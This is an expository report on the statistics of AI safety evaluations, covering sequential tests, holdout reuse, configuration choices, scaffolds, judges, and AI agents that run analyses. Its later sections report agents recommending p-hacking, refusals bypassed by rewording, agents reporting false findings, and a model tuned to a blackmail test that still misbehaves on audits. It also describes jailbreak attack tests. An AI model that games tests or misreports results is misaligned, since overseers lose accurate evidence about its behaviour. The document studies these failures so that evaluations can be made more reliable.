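Still, there are good reasons to look at results before a test ends. *Datasets for Online Controlled Experiments* (Liu, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a shop that plans a four-week test of a "free delivery" banner. If the banner is clearly losing sales after two weeks, the shop should take it down. Likewise, if a model gives harmful answers to half of the first 100 requests in a 500-request test, the team has little reason to run the other 400.

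### Tests that allow constant checking

Johari and colleagues wanted p-values that users could check at any time. They call a p-value "always valid" if, when the null hypothesis is true, it has at most a 5% chance of being below 0.05 when the user stops the test, however the user decides when to stop. The same must hold for every other significance level.

Their method is the mixture sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, it computes how probable the data are if there is a real difference of size θ, divided by how probable they are if there is none. Nobody knows θ in advance, so the test averages this ratio over a range of plausible values:

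Λ = ∫ [probability of the data given θ / probability of the data given no difference] dH(θ),

where H describes how much weight each possible difference gets. The test declares a difference the first time Λ reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the highest Λ so far (or 1, if that is smaller).

This works because, when there is no difference, Λ behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1 and, on average, each new observation leaves it unchanged. A gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The team can therefore check Λ after every request, and the chance of a false positive over the whole test is still at most 5%.

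The drawback is that the test requires stronger evidence at any given moment. Suppose the old chatbot gives harmful answers to 4% of 500 requests, and H is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A gap of about 2.8 points between two independent runs would be significant in an ordinary test, but the sequential test requires about 5.2. For the earlier result of 6% against 4%, Λ is only about 1.2.

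Johari and colleagues, who worked for or advised Optimizely, compared their sequential test with an ordinary fixed-size test on more than 40,000 past A/B tests from a commercial platform. They set the ordinary test's sample size using the effect later observed, which is an unrealistically good guess. The sequential test sometimes finished sooner but could also need two to three times as many observations. When they assumed that the guess had been wrong by 30% or 50%, the sequential test was typically much shorter. The choice of H made little difference in their simulations, where an H whose variance was wrong by a factor of ten lengthened the average test by less than 10%.

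The two-version comparison uses an approximation that works well for large samples. Three harmful answers are too few for it, so a team should set a minimum number of requests before the first check. The guarantee covers only the decision when to stop, not changes to the judge or the prompts halfway through. Testing several metrics requires a further correction. Bonferroni's works at any stopping time, but the usual Benjamini-Hochberg procedure doesn't always.

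An evaluation that adds requests in batches needs a method like this if the results so far influence whether there will be another batch. It doesn't need one if the team fixes the total in advance and sticks to it, even if people see the results as they come in, or if the test ends because the budget ran out and the results didn't influence the budget. A team that wants only a few checks can plan them in advance and use a stricter significance level for each. For five equally spaced checks, a level of about 0.016 at each keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. To approve a model rather than raise an alarm, the team can wait until the whole always-valid confidence interval lies below the largest increase it would accept.

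### Tuning a model to the test

These corrections assume that the model stays the same during testing. But teams usually change something after a bad result and rerun the same test.

Suppose the chatbot answers 50 of the 500 requests harmfully and the dashboard shows which ones. The team adds rules to a safety filter until all 50 are blocked, and the score falls from 10% to zero. If the rules catch only a tenth of the harmful answers to requests the team hasn't seen, the chatbot still answers 9% of new requests harmfully. The score now mainly measures whether the filter works on those 500 requests, so the team can no longer use it to estimate the model's behaviour in general.

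This can happen even if the team never sees a request. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions, describes an attack on a test with hidden yes-or-no answers. A contestant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them. The vote adds up their small advantages, so the final submission gets a high score but is useless on any other data.

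Reusing a test can inflate the score even when no one intends such an attack. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst following a common procedure. The analyst had 10,000 training examples, another 10,000 held-out examples, and 10,000 variables, none of which had any connection to the label. The analyst picked the variables that correlated with the label in both sets, combined the 500 strongest, and measured accuracy on the held-out set. The measured accuracy was over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%, because the analyst had used the held-out examples both to choose the variables and to grade the result.

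### Limiting what a hidden test reveals

Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout", which uses an algorithm called Thresholdout to control the analyst's access to the hidden data. On a safety platform it would work roughly as follows. The team has a visible set of requests, and the platform keeps a hidden set from the same source. When the team asks for a model's harm rate, the platform calculates it on both sets. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold with a little random noise added, the platform reports the visible rate, so the team learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, the platform reports the hidden rate with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget reaches zero, the platform stops answering.

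The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true rate until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided few of them reveal overfitting (a visible score that no longer matches the true rate). But the formula in Dwork and colleagues' theorem has very large constants. For 100 questions, a budget of ten and answers accurate to within 5 points with 95% probability, it gives a hidden set of about 55 million items. Dwork and colleagues say these settings aren't meant for direct use, and in their experiment a hidden set of 10,000 items with a threshold of 4 points was enough to prevent overfitting.

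Even 10,000 is 20 times the 500 requests in our example, and 4 points is twice the change the team cares about, from 4% to 6%. The theorem also requires hidden items drawn independently from one source, but people often write safety prompts as variations on a few themes.

A release gate can use a simpler method, based on the reasoning behind their second method, SparseValidate. The platform tells the team only "pass" or "fail", and the process ends at the first pass. A team making its tenth submission has therefore learned only one thing from the hidden test, that the first nine failed. Because the team learns so little, a Bonferroni correction that limits the chance of wrongly passing each of ten submissions to 0.5% keeps the overall chance of passing an unacceptable one at 5% or less, however the team adapts. But the results don't help engineers find out what went wrong, so they need a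 separate visible set for that.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, also restricts feedback. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Because scores have a maximum, a contestant can receive only a limited number of new ones, however many submissions they make. With k submissions and n test items, the error in the best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the random-guessing attack can produce an error of the order of √(k/n), which grows much faster with k.

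This guarantee is weak for small tests. With 500 items and 100 submissions, the expression comes to about 0.28, or 28 percentage points, before any constant factor. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the exponent from 1/3 to 0.4 by adding randomness. The Ladder also assumes one account per contestant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, which is a concern if several teams at one company share what they learn.

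The Ladder has a more basic problem as a safety tool, which is that it tracks only the best score so far. If a new version of the chatbot is more harmful than the last one, the team will see the old, better score again. That may be acceptable in a contest to build the best filter, but it means the Ladder can't show when a model has gotten worse.

It's also unclear how much damage ordinary reuse does. Blum and Hardt tried the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition. It produced almost the same ranking as the organiser's usual method, because little overfitting had occurred. They suggest that people who check only whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best are already, in effect, following the Ladder.

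### Evidence from safety tests

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested safety filters on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. The filter with the highest accuracy on the public prompts dropped from 91% on those to 34% on the new ones. The new prompts were also of a harder kind, so tuning to the public prompts may explain only part of the drop.

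*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct experiment by Anthropic. The test put a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The researchers generated thousands of similar situations and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the assistant behaved well. The simplest version of this training data reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. Responses that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

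Training on these situations nearly solved the problem as measured by that test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits that the researchers had kept out of the training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They also tried training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas. This data looked much less like the test, but a far smaller amount of it produced the same improvement on the test, and the resulting model also did better on the audits.

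A hidden set like those Thresholdout and the Ladder rely on might not have revealed the problem. The training situations resembled the test without copying it, so a model trained on them would probably also have done well on hidden situations in the same style. The audits were informative because they covered different kinds of behaviour. Anthropic had used similar training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. That model's blackmail rate on the test was near zero, but in situations far from the training data it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which never received that training.

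## How the choice of configuration changes the measured safety of a model

A team can get a different safety score from the same model on the same requests by choosing a different configuration, without retrying the test or tuning the model to it.

### How one honest run can mislead

Suppose the chatbot team runs its 500 requests once and the judge marks 35 replies (7%) as harmful. The gate allows 5%. The team reads the 35 replies and finds that 12 open with a refusal and then give only general information that anyone could find in a newspaper. The team then changes the grading instructions so that such replies count as harmless. The rate falls to 23 out of 500, or 4.6%, and the model passes.

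The new grading instructions may well be better. But if the first result had been 4.6%, nobody would have read the replies so closely, and the team would have kept the old instructions. The team also checked only the replies the judge had marked as harmful. The other 465 may include harmful replies that the judge missed, and counting those would have raised the rate.

The 5% error rate of a significance test holds only if the researchers would have done the same analysis whatever the data had looked like. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that this condition can fail even when researchers choose their hypothesis in advance and analyse their data only once. If different data would have led them to a different, equally defensible analysis, the one they did is in effect one of many, so they can have a multiple-comparisons problem without noticing.

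*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed how quickly such choices add up. It simulated psychology experiments with no real effect, in which the researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a disappointing result, control for gender, and drop one of three conditions. Each choice looks innocent, but with all four available, 61% of the experiments produced a result significant at the 0.05 level.

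### Counting the forks of a safety run

Every setting in a configuration is a fork. Say the chatbot team has three reasonable versions of the standing instructions, two scaffolds (a plain chat loop and one with web search) and two temperatures. It could use any of three judges, count unusable replies as refusals or leave them out, and count partial help as harmful or not. That makes

3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144

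configurations. Suppose their harm rates form a bell curve around 8%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. About 7% of the configurations, or ten of the 144, would then fall below the 5% limit, and the team could defend any of those ten in a report. Sending more requests wouldn't remove these differences.

Vaccaro names about 30 choices in experiments on AI agents, including some few people would think of, such as how many requests the researcher sends at once. To show how much results can vary, she also ran a simulation that tested whether language models show anchoring. This is the human tendency to let a number seen earlier pull a later estimate towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications.

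On the anchoring index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Across the specifications, scores ranged from below zero, meaning the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different families that happened to agree and present their agreement as evidence that the result was robust.

Some of this spread is presumably genuine, though, since a good experiment should give different results for two models that respond differently to anchors. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration, and it can't show how often a researcher would reach a wrong conclusion, because nobody knows which conclusion is right.

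### The same models in four scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much configuration affects the safety scores of six models as they stood in February 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The paper's October 1, 2026 version gives different figures from earlier versions.

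He used four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. XSTest and OR-Bench, combined into one benchmark, test whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound harmful. The last benchmark measures sycophancy, which here means agreeing with an opinion because the user holds it.

Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the draft answer, and the first copy may revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each one separately and combines the answers. After exclusions, 60,112 scored evaluations remained.

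The overall share of safe answers was 75.9% for direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat configurations as equivalent if their averages differed by no more than 2 percentage points, and ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold met that standard. The 7.3-point drop under map-reduce (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1) means about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

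The small average change for the multi-agent scaffold came from larger changes that partly cancelled out. The scaffold lowered scores on BBQ by 7.6 points and raised them on TruthfulQA by 4.1. Many BBQ questions describe an ambiguous situation, and the right answer is "unknown". Accuracy on those rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but it fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the passage contained the answer. The critic's instructions to look for bias may have made the models too reluctant to name anyone. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras compared direct questions with three four-step chains that differed only in how strongly they told the model to check for bias. On questions with a clear answer, the models answered "unknown" 9.4% of the time when asked directly and 31.6% of the time with the strongest instructions. The extra steps alone don't explain the difference, since the chain with the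 mildest instructions changed each model's BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points.

Averages over models can also mislead a company that is deciding whether to approve a scaffold, because they can hide large changes in individual models. The map-reduce scaffold changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points. But the share of questions on which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8% on the same questions.

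### Multiple choice or the model's own words

Part of the map-reduce drop probably occurs because three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice and the step that splits up a question usually leaves out the answer options. Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold. The options were visible in 75 of them at the start, but in no more than five at any of the three sub-question positions. He then put the options back for 200 questions and tried this on five models. Four recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss, and Llama 4 recovered none.

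These results led him to compare answer formats directly. Five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. The table gives the share of safe or correct answers. MMLU and the questions about AI facts served as controls because they have no safety content.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Own words | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
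| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |

The format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points in every row except the last, where the gap was not significant. It also changed the ranking. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple choice, scoring 57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but when the models answered in their own words, Opus scored 75.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%. The developer of either model could therefore truthfully publish a test in which its model beat the other.

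A program read the multiple-choice letters, while a language model judged the free answers. Because the scoring method changed along with the format, the gaps don't prove that the models behave better in one format than in the other.

### Changing only the scorer

An earlier version of Gringras's study identified refusals by searching for typical phrases. His registered plan had specified a language-model judge, and he later returned to it. The two methods agreed only modestly on the 11,622 answers that needed a judge, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

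Relying on the phrase search would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. With the new judge, an apparent drop of 14.2 points for DeepSeek became a rise of 3.6 points, and the estimated rate at which intermediate steps leaked information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. A second language model agreed with the new judge on about 95% of a sample, which is reassuring, but both could be making the same mistakes.

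Even the rules for reading multiple-choice answers changed the scores. Llama 4 often reasons at length and mentions several options before it settles on one. Taking the last option it named instead of an earlier one raised its score on one set of bias questions from 76.7% to 93.0%. For Gemini 3 Pro, whether ReAct looked harmful depended on how Gringras treated unreadable answers. With ReAct, the model's multiple-choice score fell by 1.6 points if those answers counted as unsafe, but rose by 0.6 points if they were left out.

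### One number for everything

Gringras tested whether such differences average out when a company combines all its benchmarks into one safety score. The test used a generalizability coefficient, which estimates how much of the difference between models' combined scores comes from the models themselves and would therefore persist with other scaffolds and benchmarks. The coefficient ranges from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).

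The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interval is wide partly because the calculation uses only five models. It leaves out Gemini because the provider had answered the sycophancy questions with a different version of the model. Given these data, the composite score could be anywhere from useless to very good, and Gringras argues that nobody should base a release decision on it. The estimate also depends on other choices in the analysis. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and it was 0.00 before he excluded faulty data.

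### The wrong questions, and other limits

Gringras registered his plan before collecting data, but the plan contained a serious mistake. The 500 questions meant to test sycophancy actually asked about facts, for example whether the model uses a "self-attention mechanism". When he realised this, he added real sycophancy questions through an addendum and kept the old ones as a control.

No scaffold made any model significantly worse on the old questions. If the researcher had not noticed the mistake, he would have reported that no scaffold made any model more sycophantic. On the real test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by almost 17 points. Fixing the plan in advance stops researchers from changing the measure to suit the result, but the measure they chose may still be a poor one.

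The study has other limits, most of which Gringras lists himself. Claude Opus 4.6 did much of the work of building the test software and was also one of the models tested. When its results are excluded, the map-reduce drop shrinks to 5.6 points, and the small average effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. The scaffolds were simple, and a configuration error halved the answer length he had planned for them. The sycophancy questions came from an earlier Claude model, which might help or hurt Opus. None of the benchmarks covers deception or dangerous abilities, so we don't know whether tests of those depend as much on the configuration.

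### When the test includes an attack

Tests in which someone actively attacks the model have even more settings. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) examined tests of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They ran GCG, a well-known automated attack, against one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request.

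The runs differed only in details that a careful researcher might settle either way, such as the template that formats the conversation or the numerical precision of the model. The attack succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time in versions with a system prompt, and 47% of the time without one. In another experiment, mishandling an invisible space character reduced the success rate by 28%. Such mistakes are hard to notice because they cause no error message. They weaken the attack, so the model appears safer than it is.

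The choice of judge had a similarly large effect. Beyer and colleagues had two popular judges grade more than five million replies, and the resulting success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. If a judge is unusually lenient towards one model, a comparison between models will partly measure that leniency.

The usual sets of harmful prompts also contain only 100 to 500 items, and some studies use as few as 40. With 150 prompts and a success rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58% even when the configuration stays the same.

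Beyer and colleagues concede that small tests are cheap, let researchers try ideas quickly, and are good enough when an effect is large. If a new attack raises the success rate from 5% to 90%, a spread of 14 percentage points between configurations hardly matters. But a team that compares successive versions of a chatbot may be looking for a change of 2 points, which a spread that size could hide.

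### How often the conclusion is wrong

Safety tests rarely come with a correct answer, so it is hard to say how often a defensible configuration leads to a wrong conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examines a related problem where human labels could serve as the reference. Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for instance by whether sentences in party manifestos lean left or right on the economy, and then test whether two groups of texts differ. A safety platform does much the same when a judge labels replies and the dashboard compares two versions of a chatbot.

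One paper repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 language models and several prompts per task. It tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. The model labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels in about 31% of cases for the best models and in 50% for the smallest.

These percentages are balanced averages. Labels from GPT-4o, one of the best models in the study, produced a significant difference in 26% of the comparisons where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Mistakes were most common when the p-value was near 0.05, where a few different labels can change the result.

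Some of these disagreements may reflect errors in the human labels, although Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. The models are also old, and newer judges may do better. Yet on one task, even labels with an accuracy score of 93% (weighted F1) led to wrong conclusions half the time. A judge can match the human labels on nearly every reply and still distort a comparison if its few mistakes fall mainly on one side.

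### Bad luck and cherry-picking

The 31% risk applies to someone who picks one reasonable configuration without looking at the results. Someone who wants a particular answer can try many configurations and needs only one that gives it. Using the models and prompts in the study, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed. Where a real difference existed, they could hide it in 98% of cases and reverse it in 68%.

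*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) lists more than 40 ways, short of fraud, to improve a reported result. Several are forms of cherry-picking, such as trying many random seeds or prompts and reporting the best result. Another is to give a competing model a worse set-up than one's own. The list focuses on public benchmarks, where a high score helps promote a model, but a team using a safety platform could likewise run the old version of its chatbot under a careless configuration to make the new version look like an improvement.

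The chatbot team that revised its grading instructions falls between a team that was unlucky and one that cherry-picks. It wasn't searching for a pass, but it had seen the result before it made the change. An outsider who sees only a single published number can't tell these cases apart, yet they need different safeguards. An unlucky team will happily show results from ten other configurations. A team that cherry-picks will also choose which ten to show, so someone must fix the list before the results come in and keep a record of every run. These precautions matter more when AI agents run the evaluations, since they can try many more configurations than a person can.

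### What reduced the errors

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels to reduce accidental errors. The simplest was to discard the model labels and analyse only 100 human-labelled texts. This cut the rate of false differences to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20%.

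Statistical methods that use the human labels to correct for the model's mistakes also reduced false differences, at best to the intended 5%. But with these methods, the analysis missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences. Choosing the model that agreed best with the human labels lowered the overall risk by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. The prompt's level of detail and whether it included examples accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors.

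A safety team should be careful with this advice, because a difference it fails to detect may be harmful. If people grade 100 replies from each version of the chatbot, a two-sided test will detect a rise from 4% to 6% at most about one time in ten. A small human-graded sample can help avoid false alarms or check the judge, but it is too weak for a gate that requires only "no significant worsening".

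### Running every defensible configuration

A team can report results for many configurations instead of defending one. Vaccaro, Gringras, and Baumann and colleagues all recommend some form of this. The team first lists defensible configurations, before it sees any results. Each one needs a reason for inclusion that doesn't refer to the score.

Running the whole list of configurations can take less work than it seems. The 144 configurations in the earlier example contain only 12 combinations of instructions, scaffold and temperature. The other choices affect only the scoring, so the team can apply them to stored replies. It therefore needs 12 × 500 = 6,000 replies from the chatbot, and each of the three judges has to grade each reply once.

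If there are too many configurations to run them all, the team can run a random sample. Suppose there are 1,000 configurations and a tenth of them exceed the limit. A sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of these. If only 1% exceed the limit, the chance is about 26%. A random sample therefore shows the typical spread fairly well but can easily miss a rare bad configuration, so the team should also run the ones it expects to be worst.

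The next step is to report all the results in order of size. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) call this a specification curve. It is a chart with one point per configuration, sorted from lowest to highest, and marks underneath that show which settings produced each point. Here is a small invented example in table form, with 500 requests per configuration:

| Instructions | Scaffold | Judge | Harmful answers |
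|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Chat loop | A | 3.2% |
| Cautious | Chat loop | B | 4.0% |
| Cautious | Web search | A | 4.6% |
| Helpful | Chat loop | A | 5.4% |
| Cautious | Web search | B | 5.8% |
| Helpful | Chat loop | B | 6.6% |
| Helpful | Web search | A | 8.8% |
| Helpful | Web search | B | 10.6% |

Three of the eight configurations would pass a gate at 5%, and a team that reported only the first row would make its model look very safe. Across the full table, the helpful instructions add an average of about 3.5 points compared with the cautious ones, web search adds about 2.7, and judge B adds about 1.3. Changing the standing instructions could therefore matter more than changing the judge.

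For a release decision, the team should also identify the worst credible case, here 10.6%. The highest of several results tends to be too high by chance. If all eight configurations had the same true rate of 6.1%, the average in the table, and each were tested on fresh requests, the highest result would average about 7.7%. Since 10.6% is well above that, luck is an unlikely explanation. A second run of that configuration on new requests would show whether its rate is really that high.

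The method can also test whether a new version is worse than the old one. The team runs both versions under every configuration and plots the gaps between their results. It can then swap the two versions' results for about half the requests, chosen at random, using the same swaps in every configuration, and recompute the curve. Repeating this several hundred times shows how often a curve as lopsided as the original appears when the versions don't differ. Counting the significant gaps isn't a proper test, because the configurations share requests and often replies.

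Gringras built his curve from 18 specifications, varying which benchmarks and models to include and how to treat unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18, so that finding doesn't depend on those three choices. But the curve is narrow, because he had listed 29 choices in his plan and all 18 specifications reuse the same stored answers.

A specification curve also can't reveal a mistake that affects every configuration. When Gringras tested some commercial agent frameworks, he found a 48-point gap between two of them on questions about AI facts. His scoring program had treated the word "I", in sentences such as "I can determine that", as an answer letter. After he fixed the bug, the gap was 15 points. The curve had not revealed the bug, and he found it only by reading the raw replies beside their scores.

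### Configurations that nobody will use

An engineer might reasonably object that the company will deploy its chatbot in one configuration, so results from the other 143 are irrelevant. Gringras's experiments partly support this objection. His map-reduce scaffold left multiple-choice options out of the sub-questions, but few customers send a chatbot multiple-choice questions. He also tried a map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, in which every step receives the original question. On 50 bias questions, DeepSeek's score fell 4 points with the LangChain version and 28 points with his own. The engineer would therefore learn little about the company's particular scaffold from a warning about map-reduce in general.

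If the company will use only one scaffold and one set of instructions, the team should test those and give them the most weight. This is also Gringras's main recommendation. But however well the team knows its deployment, it must still decide which judge to use, what to do with unusable replies and whether partial help counts as harmful.

Removing weak configurations doesn't solve the problem either. When Baumann and colleagues kept only the seven best models, they could still produce a false difference for about 70% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and hide a real difference in 68% of cases. The set-ups in Beyer and colleagues' attack experiment were all genuine attempts to run the attack properly.

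The model may also be used in more set-ups than the engineer expects. If the company sells access to it, customers will write their own instructions and scaffolds. People who want to misuse the model will look for whatever set-up makes it comply. A sensible rule is to list a deployment setting if someone can name a customer, planned product or realistic attacker that would use it, and to list a scoring rule if a competent reviewer would accept it.

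The team shouldn't have the final say over the list, because it can lower the average by adding mild configurations. The average in the table above is 6.1%. If the team added 16 more variants with cautious instructions and an average rate of 4.4%, the average would fall just below the 5% limit, but the worst case would still be 10.6%.

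## When AI agents run and interpret the evaluations

The chatbot team with 144 defensible configurations would once have needed an engineer to work through them, and the time this took limited such searches. Now anyone on the team can ask an AI agent whether any reasonable way of scoring the replies brings the harm rate under 5%. If the platform has stored the replies, the agent may answer in seconds.

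An agent may also search through several analyses without being asked to. Someone who ran them all personally would know how many there were, but a user who sees only the agent's final report may not, and so can't correct for the ones it leaves out.

Almost all the evidence on this comes from outside AI safety. The fullest account from inside a company is about product experiments at Meta, and the controlled studies mostly use data from social science, economics and health.

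### Meta's agent for A/B tests

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's ABTest Agent, which helps employees retrieve, check and diagnose the results of A/B tests. Language models sometimes produce made-up numbers, and they can answer the same question differently on different days. Meta therefore lets the model choose which procedures to run and in what order, but uses fixed code to compute every number in the tables and figures of the agent's report.

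In an early version, the model wrote its own Python code to fetch data. This was slow, and mistakes appeared only when the code ran. The model now mostly uses command-line tools that accept a fixed set of arguments and reject a faulty request before computing anything.

The agent has 97 "skills", which are written instructions that the model loads for a particular kind of task. Fifty-two concern whether a result can be trusted, including topics such as statistical validity, how users are assigned to versions, missing data and the causes of odd readings. Only 12 are for fetching and analysing results, although such requests make up 45% of the agent's use.

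Suppose an employee asks for a report on an experiment every morning. The model looks up which dates have data and requests results for only those dates. Its standing instructions require a data-integrity check with every request. It then fills in a report template. The software releases the report only if every section has content and every table and figure can be traced to the output of a fixed tool. Otherwise it returns an error, and the model has to repair the report. This check matters most for scheduled reports, since an omission in free-form text is easy to overlook when nobody is supervising.

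Meta also connected the agent to a question-and-answer forum, where it had no template to fill in and no output to cite. Another language model judged a smaller share of its answers correct there. Skills have a similar weakness. If the model doesn't load the relevant skill, it doesn't follow that skill's instructions, and no error appears.

A safety platform could copy most of this design. The agent would choose the tests, and fixed code would count the harmful answers and compute the confidence interval. The template could require every report to state the number of excluded replies. But if a language model judges which answers are harmful, the count will include its mistakes.

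### Requests for a better result

Meta's design protects the calculation but not the choice of what to calculate. Daley and colleagues report that the agent recommended p-hacking, which means searching for an analysis that gives a significant result, in "a number of sessions". It suggested, for example, removing readings from unfavorable days. Employees also asked for such help. One asked whether the new version showed a significant result in any seven-day period. Another said the result would be significant without a certain date and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to exclude that date. Prompts like these occasionally worked.

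Both requests can produce false positives. A four-week test of a useless change has about a 19% chance of showing a significant difference in at least one of its four separate weeks, and there are 18 other seven-day periods to try. In a two-week test, dropping the single worst day raises the chance of a false improvement from 2.5% to about 6%, if all days are equally noisy. Fixed code would compute each of these p-values correctly, and the template as described would not reject them.

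Meta now audits finished sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions made after the fact, and experiments extended after someone saw the results. Meta allows people to look anywhere while debugging, but a decision to launch should be based on the metrics, success criteria and duration that the team fixed before the experiment began.

Daley and colleagues don't report how many sessions involved p-hacking, what share of all sessions that was, or how often the agent refused. They also don't give the audit's results, so nobody outside Meta can tell how many cases it catches or whether any product launched because of a p-hacked result.

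A safety team that copied this audit would need to look for attempts to avoid significant results, not just attempts to reach them. Meta's employees wanted significant results, but a team facing a gate that requires "no significant worsening" wants nonsignificant ones, which are easier to get. In an invented example, the old chatbot gives 20 harmful answers to 500 requests and the new one gives 40. The p-value is about 0.008, so the new version fails. The team then asks the agent to concentrate on the 100 requests most relevant to its customers. If the rates there are the same, the counts are 4 and 8, the p-value is about 0.23, and the new version passes.

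### How the wording of a request matters

Asher and colleagues tested two widely used coding agents in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (2026). The agents could refuse to p-hack, but rewording the request got around the refusals. Daley and colleagues compare this to the employee who asked for valid reasons to drop a date. Neutral wording, or wording that just hinted at a preferred direction, had only modest effects, according to the summary in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026).

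Even an innocent request can lead an agent to report a false finding if it leaves the choice of analysis open. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four recent agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analysis fixed in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. The agents reported one at rates ranging from 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 98%, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%.

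The agents sometimes corrected for multiple comparisons, but this didn't solve the problem because they had chosen which comparisons to count after looking at the data. In another test, on real survey data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but still chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when that analysis gave a significant result. An agent's assurance that it hasn't p-hacked is therefore weak evidence.

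A prompt's wording can also change an agent's conclusion while barely changing its estimates. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) had Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, with 20 runs for each agent and prompt. One prompt told the agents to choose, among defensible approaches, the result closest to the hypothesis. With that prompt, the share of Claude Code's estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be chance, and Codex's share barely changed. For Claude Code, the instruction changed only the agent's verdict on whether its estimates supported the hypothesis.

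This is a gap in Meta's kind of protection, which controls the tables more tightly than the text around them. On a safety platform, the gate should take the harm rate directly from the fixed code and should not count an agent's statement that the model "meets the safety standard" as a result.

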